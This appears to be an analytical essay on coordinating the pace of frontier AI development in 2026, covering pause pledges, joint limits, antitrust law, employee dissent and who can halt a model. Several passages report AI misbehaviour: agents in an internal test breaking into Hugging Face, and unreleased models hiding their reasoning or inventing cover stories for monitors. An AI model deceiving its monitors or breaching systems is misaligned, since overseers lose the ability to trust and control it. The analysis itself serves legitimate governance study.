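The race model partly supports the argument about rivals. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a team that pledges complete safety whatever the others do, but the case is easy to work out. In the first example, competition between two teams led to a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If one team makes the pledge and the other believes it, the other no longer has to fear that its rival will cut corners, and its best response is to raise its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls to about 12 per cent, and even the team that made the pledge benefits, as its payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

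With five teams, the other four still fear one another. The same pledge lowers the chance of disaster only from 80 to about 75 per cent, and the team that makes it has almost no chance of winning. An unconditional promise therefore reduces the risk a lot when there is one serious rival who believes it, but only a little when there are several rivals. The pledge does not make the world less safe in either case. Anthropic's fear that it would depends on assuming that losing the careful company's research and influence would seriously harm safety.

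A promise also has to be credible to work. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. If Anthropic made a new pledge to pause, its competitors would have less reason to relax.

### Calls for a joint limit

Seven months after version 3.0, Amodei publicly asked the industry to slow down together. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much from the models of that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face breach had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve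 months. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each company admits embedded evaluators. Then companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

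Days earlier Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards. He also wrote that OpenAI was steering its research towards AI that improves itself, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Yet he doubted that greatly accelerating such research was the right collective choice.

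Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Musk endorsed the call but thought that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new abilities from the public. Holding them back would do little about accidents like the July breach, which happened during testing. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's delay of a model over safety and security concerns.

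*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a paper prompted by Amodei's essay, helps explain why such a call might matter. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. If the danger beyond that level is low enough and the firms are impatient enough, both race forever. At intermediate levels of danger, racing together and pacing together are both stable. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but even very fast safety research does not rule out a race.

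When the danger looks moderate, a firm will slow down if it expects the other to, and a public exchange between chief executives could create that expectation. The same exchange achieves nothing when the danger looks low. If Amodei and Altman came to think in the summer of 2026 that the danger had grown, that would explain why they wanted a joint limit then and not in 2023.

On 22 November OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that developers promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring their models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower number means a better model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives figures, on a logarithmic scale, for test data drawn from OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Major abilities in hacking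 and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and OpenAI expects more between 0.68 and 0.7.

Pachocki did not give a number for the limit or a starting date. He acknowledged that companies' scores are hard to compare because they use different test data, and that letting a model reason for longer increases its abilities without changing its perplexity. A company could therefore obey the limit and still build something much more dangerous. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, but Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no public response from other laboratories.

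### Would companies keep to it?

A company that had agreed to a limit would be tempted to break it in secret. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, however, information about rivals' capabilities raises the danger. Their teams race once and have no agreement to keep, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to hurry. Companies with a continuing agreement can also use this information to check that the others are keeping to it.

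OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores could help or harm safety. Pachocki accepted that it gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared measures outweighed this. If no agreement follows, the decision will mainly have shown rivals how quickly they need to improve to keep up.

After the Bhopal disaster, the American chemical industry's main trade association made members sign up to Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme with codes on pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. In its early years the programme relied on peer pressure, with no explicit sanctions for firms that ignored the codes. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used government data on toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were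 more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

This does not prove that joining made firms dirtier, since the two groups differed in other ways. But Responsible Care did not visibly speed up improvement, even though a recent catastrophe and a powerful industry association should have helped peer pressure work. King and Lenox concluded that firms will take advantage of such a programme unless it can punish them. Bad performers gain the most from membership because they share the group's good reputation without paying to improve.

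AI companies may find it easier to police one another than chemical companies did under Responsible Care, because so few of them are at the frontier. Embedded evaluators could also provide some of the independent checking that Responsible Care lacked. But the companies choose their own evaluators. Neither Amodei's first step nor the White House accord Altman cited in support of common limits sets a penalty for a company that fails its review.

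### Incumbents and antitrust law

Critics suspect that joint limits would mainly protect the leading companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it, and was about to sell shares, when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed to slow it down. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies" to hold China back. Amodei's own statement that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage" gives these critics some support.

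One reply is that Amodei has, according to Lawfare, repeatedly asked for rules that place fewer burdens on smaller companies away from the frontier. This is a fair answer for start-ups, but they were never the main threat to Anthropic. The rivals with the most to lose are those just behind the leaders, such as Meta and xAI.

For companies behind the leaders, the design of a limit matters more than anyone's motives. A ceiling of the kind Pachocki proposes would bind the leaders first and let others catch up while they waited. A cap on the rate of progress would tend to keep companies in their current order, since a follower could not close the gap by moving faster than the leader. Audits and evaluators also cost smaller developers more in proportion to their revenue. Leading companies are accused of supporting limits to protect their position, but it would be strange for Anthropic to want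 a slower industry on purely commercial grounds, because it has fixed spending commitments. The accusation is a good reason not to let the leaders write the rules, but it is a weak argument against having any limit.

Competition law raises a more immediate difficulty. The Sherman Act forbids American competitors to agree on restraints of trade, and an agreement to hold back better products closely resembles one. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court did not accept that competition itself was the danger. The Court had also held, in a 1940 case about oil prices, that informal approval from officials does not give companies immunity, so the White House accord would probably not protect companies that used it to agree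 on a limit.

Shared research and technical standards carry less legal risk than a pact about training or release dates. A company can also slow down alone, as Anthropic did on 30 November. Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. By November he was proposing legislation that included speed limits on AI that improves itself. Companies would not be colluding by obeying such a law, and those that broke it could be punished. Its supporters would have to overcome President Trump's opposition to a slowdown.

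## How employees raise the issue, and what follows

No law or enforceable agreement yet limits how fast frontier companies develop AI, so a lot depends on arguments inside the companies, where researchers see worrying test results long before any regulator does. When people below the top try to get senior managers to attend to an issue, management scholars call it "issue selling."

### Selling an issue to the people in charge

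Dutton and Ashford's 1993 theory of issue selling starts from the fact that executives have limited attention and many issues compete for it. An employee who wants her issue heard therefore has to think about how to present it. A tester who finds that a model cheats on its tasks could describe this as a step towards losing control of AI, or as a fault that will ruin customers' software. She could propose a remedy or just report the problem. She could also tie the problem to something her managers already care about, such as an upcoming audit.

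Employees who raise an issue with allies make it look more important, and one of the allies may know an executive well. But allies may also want to change the message, and a large group can look like a faction. Raising the issue privately lets managers change their minds without embarrassment, while a company-wide post forces them to answer and may make them defensive.

An employee who raises an issue risks her reputation throughout. If managers find the issue trivial or embarrassing, they will take her less seriously next time. She may therefore save her credibility for something bigger, and small warnings may never reach top management. In 2001 Dutton, Ashford and two co-authors analysed 82 accounts of issue selling by managers at a hospital. The managers stressed how they presented an issue, who their allies were and when they raised it. Their accounts are useful evidence of what managers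 believe works, though people often misjudge why they succeeded.

An employee can also leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that members of a failing organisation can complain ("voice") or leave ("exit"). A credible threat to leave makes complaints more effective. But if the people who care most about quality leave first, the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the state railways' most demanding customers switched to lorries, leaving the railways under little pressure to improve.

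According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI* adds that they had also quarrelled with those leaders over power and credit. A resignation is therefore an imperfect signal of concern about safety, even when the person leaving gives safety as the reason.

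Hirschman also noticed that leaving an organisation does not always free people from its effects. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated in public schools. A researcher who quits an AI company also remains exposed to whatever it builds, which gives her a reason to object publicly when she leaves and to keep criticising it afterwards.

### Why researchers have leverage

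Most companies can replace an employee who threatens to quit, but a frontier company would struggle to replace one of the few people who know how to train its best models. A rival would probably hire her quickly, and she would take much of what she knows with her, whatever the terms of her contract.

Employees do not necessarily use this leverage to push for caution. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman reinstated him and resigned.

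An employee's threat to leave is less credible if she would give up shares by leaving. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million of shares that vest, or become hers, in equal parts over four years. If she leaves after one year, she gives up $3 million. Her managers know this, so they have less reason to believe she will go. She also has more to lose if they dismiss her for speaking up.

Anthropic's flotation has made it harder to predict how owning shares affects employees' leverage. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees are now millionaires. Once they can sell enough shares, they can afford to resign on principle. But an employee who still holds most of her shares would lose money if a public warning lowered their price. Non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a former employer, also weaken employees' leverage, because a company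 has less to fear from a resignation if the person leaving has to keep quiet.

Automated research may eventually matter more than either. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports METR's finding that Anthropic develops its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, largely because of AI. For now, this may make the people who direct the AI systems more valuable, because each of them gets more done. If the systems come to do most of the work without them, a hundred resignations might barely slow the company. Researchers who want to use their leverage therefore have a reason to do so soon.

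### What ethics teams found

Much of the direct evidence on how technology workers raise such issues comes from AI ethics teams, which mostly deal with problems like discrimination and privacy. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a brief by Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila, draws on interviews with 25 people who worked in or around such teams. They described three barriers:

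1. Their companies organised work around product launches, so ethical concerns rarely took priority.
2. Managers rewarded progress on metrics, and ethics is hard to put into numbers.
3. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships on which the workers relied and made it harder for them to find out what colleagues knew.

Employees who raised the issue had little support from senior leaders and had to persuade engineers and product managers one at a time, at considerable personal risk.

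For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who had recently done similar work. The interviewees had no authority over products and found it hard to explain harms that had not yet happened. They did best when they presented a concern as a matter of regulation or product quality, which is much like the issue selling Dutton and Ashford described. Concerns that fit neither description tend to drop out, leaving what Ahlawat and colleagues call a "minimum viable ethics". For example, a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine has a quality problem, but one that helps a government watch its critics may work perfectly and break no law.

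A broader study gives staff another reason to present their concerns this way. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reviews the literature on why organisations abandon AI systems, then examines cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners. Employee resistance was one of dozens of factors, and many had nothing to do with ethics, such as poor data, high costs or a lack of support from leaders.

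None of these studies focused on safety teams at frontier companies, and their findings only partly apply there. Pressure to launch is at least as strong, and reorganisations are common. Metrics are less of an obstacle because the companies score models on dangerous capabilities, although they measure deception, one of safety researchers' greatest fears, much less well. The largest difference is that safety researchers have more status. They often have the same scarce skills as the people who make models more capable, and at Anthropic the founders share their concern. Ethics workers typically struggle to get executives to listen at all, and issue selling was not designed for the problem a safety researcher at Anthropic may face, where everyone agrees about the danger and still trains the next model.

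### The computing power promised to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Jan Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised this Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Because that amount was fixed, it would fall to 4 per cent of the total if OpenAI's computing power later grew fivefold.

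Unnamed sources told *Fortune* in May 2024 that the team did not get even that, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns* reports. He also wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

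OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its work across other research groups. Before the end of the month, Leike had joined Anthropic to lead similar work. His demand was modest, since he wanted computing power that OpenAI had already promised. He also had seniority, a famous ally and executives who said they agreed with him. If he could not get it, it's hard to see how a junior researcher would have. The complaint achieved little inside the company, but it may yet cost OpenAI money, because the states that sued it in October 2026 make a similar one.

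People often cite two later reorganisations as evidence that OpenAI keeps closing its safety teams. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised the company on whether it and the world were ready for very advanced AI, announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was dispersing his AGI Readiness team. He also said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for such AI. This account is reliable because it came from Brundage himself. In February 2026 OpenAI confirmed a report by the newsletter *Platformer* that it had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, and called the change routine. That team had only six or seven members and mainly explained the company's mission to staff and the public, so its closure is weak evidence about OpenAI's technical safety research.

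OpenAI has also kept other safety staff. Its head of safety and a researcher in its Misalignment Preparedness group were among those who signed an employee letter in July 2026. The number of dissolved teams is therefore a poor measure of how much safety work the company does. The loss of contacts and knowledge is a better reason for concern. Ethics workers told Ali and her co-authors that this happened each time their company moved them.

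### Exit agreements and the right to warn

In the week Leike resigned, *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, and those who refused to sign risked losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, refused, although he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth.

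Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. *Vox* then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature on them. Within days, OpenAI dropped the promise from its exit papers and told most former employees it would not hold them to it.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six withheld their names. They asked AI companies to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risk, set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board and regulators, and tolerate open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline, but it did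 not agree to the letter's principles.

OpenAI's employees may have had their clearest win on a safety question in the dispute over exit agreements. It helped that they had documents, a journalist to publish them, and a demand the company could easily meet. Keeping the agreements would also have put off the researchers OpenAI wanted to hire.

California's SB 53 later gave legal force to some of the letter's other demands. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, and it protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks. A researcher who trains models and notices something alarming may have to rely on older, more general laws.

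### A letter that chief executives signed

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI that automates AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control it, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of AI development.

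The request was carefully limited. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now, and that the letter did not spell out how bad the danger might be. People who disagreed about whether to slow down now and how bad the danger was could therefore sign the same letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. His colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan.

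The executives who signed included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. Google told Metz and Ghaffary only that it was committed to developing AI safely (*More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Meta declined to comment to Gold (*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

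thezvi reproduces a rough count of how many employees at each company signed, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Estimated staff | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, as one would expect from the companies' histories. But signing was also easier at a company whose chief executive had signed. Some of the nine in ten Anthropic employees who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter, but others may not have seen it or may have thought it too weak. Nobody appears to have surveyed the non-signers.

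Staff signed the letter alongside executives, including their own chief executive, so they were trying to sell the issue to the government rather than to him. The letter may still have affected the companies by showing employees how many colleagues shared their worry. Suppose that each of 100 researchers would speak up for a slowdown only if at least 50 others did. All of them might privately agree, yet nobody would say anything until a list of names showed them that others agreed too. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, gave roughly this reason for signing. He wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, and that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

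The letter produced no tools by itself. Pachocki's proposal in November for a limit based on perplexity was one attempt to design one.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

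Coxon wanted companies to coordinate and suggested that even a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary. But he had no misconduct to report. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what would happen as competitive pressure grew. He has rejected the label "whistleblower" because he thinks he only said in public what AI researchers say in private.

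Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon replied that Coxon was right about what researchers believe. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He said that current models posed no such threat and that Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence. He and Coxon seem to agree about most of the facts, but Hubinger stayed to work on the problem while Coxon decided he could no longer take part.

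Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* contrasts him with earlier researchers who resigned over safety, typically after years in the job and with their shares secure. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes his sincerity easier to believe, even though he still owned shares in OpenAI, but it does not make his forecast more accurate.

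Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports the main reactions. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired his courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Some AI enthusiasts saw the resignation as part of a plot to win regulations that would favour the largest companies. Coxon said he had decided on his own to leave and then asked people in the AI safety community for advice, and they helped spread his message. This resembles the coalition-building in Dutton and Ashford's theory, except that he recruited his allies outside the company.

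Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down, which WPXI describes as a response to Coxon. Coxon probably affected the call's timing and the size of its audience more than its content, since Amodei had already signed the July letter and Anthropic had said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. The companies promised to admit outside evaluators but did not adopt a ban on improving models. In November, Coxon spoke to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

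Seven months earlier, the departure of a more senior employee, Mrinank Sharma, had drawn much less attention. Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, and wrote in his farewell message that the organisation constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* took this as a sign that the company had drifted from its principles, although Sharma said he had seen the same thing in himself and in wider society. The passage contained no specific demand that Anthropic could accept or refuse.

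### Models that staff do not want to release

By November, some employees doubted that their companies should release their newest models. *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be made safe for the public. In internal tests, some of these models had hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them.

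Some sources thought the problems were fixable, others wanted to keep the best models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would put profit first.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to a recent delay in training. It also objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This seems right, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test. A company that kept its best model to itself could also use it to build a more powerful one, while fewer outsiders could see what was happening.

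It's difficult to know how widespread these doubts are. OpenAI and Anthropic have roughly 16,000 employees between them, so two dozen people would be about 0.15 per cent of the staff even if all of them worked there. They may be the employees who know the models best, or just those most willing to talk to a reporter. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Testimony under oath would be better evidence than anonymous quotations.

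No policy change is known to have resulted from the report. Anthropic's delay of 30 November came six days later, but it is not known whether staff had asked for it.

### Responsible employees, irresponsible company

Coxon said his former colleagues at Anthropic understood the stakes well but felt they had to build the technology themselves because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, a company can act irresponsibly even when most of its people are responsible.

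Selection could produce this result. Suppose that 30 of 100 equally skilled researchers think the next model is too dangerous to train, so they resign or never apply. The other 70 train it without misgivings. A survey of the staff would then find almost no dissent, even though nearly a third of the people qualified to judge had objected.

Employees who have doubts but stay may reason that someone less careful would replace them. Each of them could be right, but the company could not train the model if they all left. Information also gets lost between people. A seriously worried tester may soften her report to avoid seeming alarmist, and her manager may soften it again before an executive reads it. By OpenAI's account, early warnings about its agents got lost between teams before the Hugging Face breach.

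The dispute over Anthropic's internal culture partly fits this argument. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company remained true to its vision and wanted companies to compete on safety.

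Other former employees had almost the opposite complaint. *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an NDTV opinion column, reports them saying that the company's view of existential risk was hard to contradict when talking to colleagues. Both complaints could be true. Staff might all agree that AI could be catastrophic, and also agree that Anthropic must therefore build it first. A safety-minded company most needs somebody to question the second belief, and a shared sense of mission makes that harder. One former employee, quoted by The Week, said that many colleagues think it "responsible" for the company to acquire more power because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit.

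One weakness of the argument is that mechanisms like these are easy to propose but hard to test. If a study found that Anthropic does not screen out sceptics when it hires, a critic could reply that it does so indirectly, by looking for people who fit the culture.

Other evidence suggests that companies sometimes act on employees' concerns. Such concerns led to Anthropic's training interventions in February and April 2026 and, reportedly, to OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. In these cases, staff had found a specific fault in a model or training process, and managers could act on it without giving up the company's strategy. Coxon and some of the people who spoke to Mills were questioning the strategy itself. Presenting their case better is unlikely to persuade executives to stop training while those executives believe that a less careful rival would take their place.

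## Who in a company has the power to stop a model

In most companies, the board of directors may be able to overrule executives who want to keep training a model that worries their staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have also set up bodies that are supposed to hold the business to its mission when the mission conflicts with profit.

To stop a model, such a body needs formal authority, which may be a right to halt training or release, or only a right to replace the person who decides. It also needs information, because directors cannot act on a test result they have never heard of. Even with both, it has little real power if staff and investors can reverse its decision within a week and force out the members who made it.

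| Who | Formal authority | Source of information | Who could make them back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Dismiss the chief executive | Mostly the chief executive and his staff | Employees and investors, who did |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Halt a release | Mostly the company's staff | Employees and investors, though they would have less at stake |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Choose most of the directors | Mostly the company and its directors | The founders and staff, if they refused to go along |
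| Mark Zuckerberg at Meta | Decide almost anything | His own staff | Nobody inside the company |
| Embedded evaluators | None | Their own access, within limits | The company, which sets the terms |

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI was controlled by a non-profit whose directors had no duty to make money for investors. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Sam Altman had helped design this structure to keep market incentives from distorting the company's work. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed him as chief executive. They told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

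The directors clearly had the authority to remove Altman, but they could not keep him out. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to go. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. If the directors had held out, they might have controlled a company with almost no staff. They had also explained their decision badly, giving employees who might have sided with them only one vague phrase to judge it by.

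The board had been short of information long before that. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

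People still dispute why the board acted. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that an outside law firm had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, but its new chair cited them in reply to Toner. During the crisis, Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought might be dangerous. A source told the Verge that the board never received such a letter.

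A board's distrust of its chief executive may also be a safety issue. If the board cannot believe what the chief executive tells it about safety tests, it cannot oversee safety, even if no particular model has alarmed it.

The board also had not ordered anyone to stop a model, so the episode is only indirect evidence of what would happen if a board did. Employees stood to lose a popular leader and perhaps a windfall. They would have lost far less from an order to hold back one model for two months, and might have complained but accepted it. Dismissing the chief executive is too drastic a remedy for most disagreements about safety, so a board that has no other remedy will seldom use this one.

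### A committee that can halt a release

OpenAI has since created a body with a narrower power, the Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member when it was set up in May 2024 but left that September. In October 2025 the company turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26 per cent stake and the right to appoint and remove every director of the corporation.

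The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charities in their states and could have gone to court to block the change, which gave them leverage to set conditions. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's memorandum with California gives the committee explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures, including halting a release that would otherwise meet the company's safety thresholds. The states also required the business's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security.

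This is stronger formal authority than most boards give a committee. But ordinarily, an internal advisory group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, then Altman or a person he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the committee has to notice a problem and step in. None of OpenAI's halts in 2026 is publicly known to have come from the committee.

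A veto over releases would also not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal test. The committee could have demanded better isolation of the test machines, but only if somebody had told it about the early warnings.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined it in September 2026, though he may observe meetings of the business's board without a vote.

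The committee is in a better position to survive a serious fight than the 2023 board was. It can ask for a delay without removing anyone, and if the company ignored it, two attorneys general could try to enforce the terms OpenAI agreed to. But investors and staff with shares would still know that a long halt was costing them money.

### What a public benefit corporation must weigh

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives that benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", and suggests that the duty could lead some investors to discount the stock.

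The law requires directors to balance different interests but does not say how much weight each should get. A court will generally uphold a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it and did not make a choice that no sensible person would approve. This gives directors who delay a model for safety a good defence against shareholders who wanted the revenue, but it protects directors who release the model almost as well against claims that they were reckless.

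Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Together they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's flotation, 2 per cent of the company was worth about $30 billion, but $2 million would have bought about 24,000 shares, so a modest pension fund could bring a case. If an Anthropic model disabled a hospital, the patients could sue for their injuries, but unless they owned enough shares, they could not sue to make the directors weigh their interests properly before the next release.

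OpenAI differs from Anthropic because a charity controls it, and attorneys general can act on the public's behalf when a charity's directors neglect its purpose. At Anthropic, whether a model is stopped depends almost entirely on who the directors are.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders' votes decide who fills the other three seats. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust's current chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health.

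The trust does not run the company and cannot order anyone to stop training. It would have to persuade its four directors, or replace them with people who agreed with it, and they would then have to outvote the other three to order a delay or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients in 2023 that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen to Anthropic. Requiring two steps does seem to make an abrupt dismissal of the chief executive less likely, but it also makes a quick halt to a dangerous model less likely if management opposes it.

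A company called Founder LLC holds the founders' 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters through one special share. Its seven members vote on how to use that share, so any four of them can control the result, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. This voting power does not depend on how much of Anthropic the founders own, and new share issues cannot dilute it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Anthropic told investors that it knew of no direct precedent for this arrangement among public companies.

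The founders cannot use their votes to remove the trust's directors directly. Their votes protect the trust in one respect, because outside investors angry about a delay cannot outvote the founders to change the company's rules. If the trust and the founders agreed to hold back a model, outside investors could do little except sell their shares.

A dispute between the trust and the founders would be different, because the founders run the company, know its models and have the loyalty of much of its staff. They also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, called the selection of five people for such decisions "a gamble of sorts" on their character. If four directors dismissed Amodei, neither share class would prevent the other founders from resigning or employees from following them, as OpenAI's employees were ready to follow Altman.

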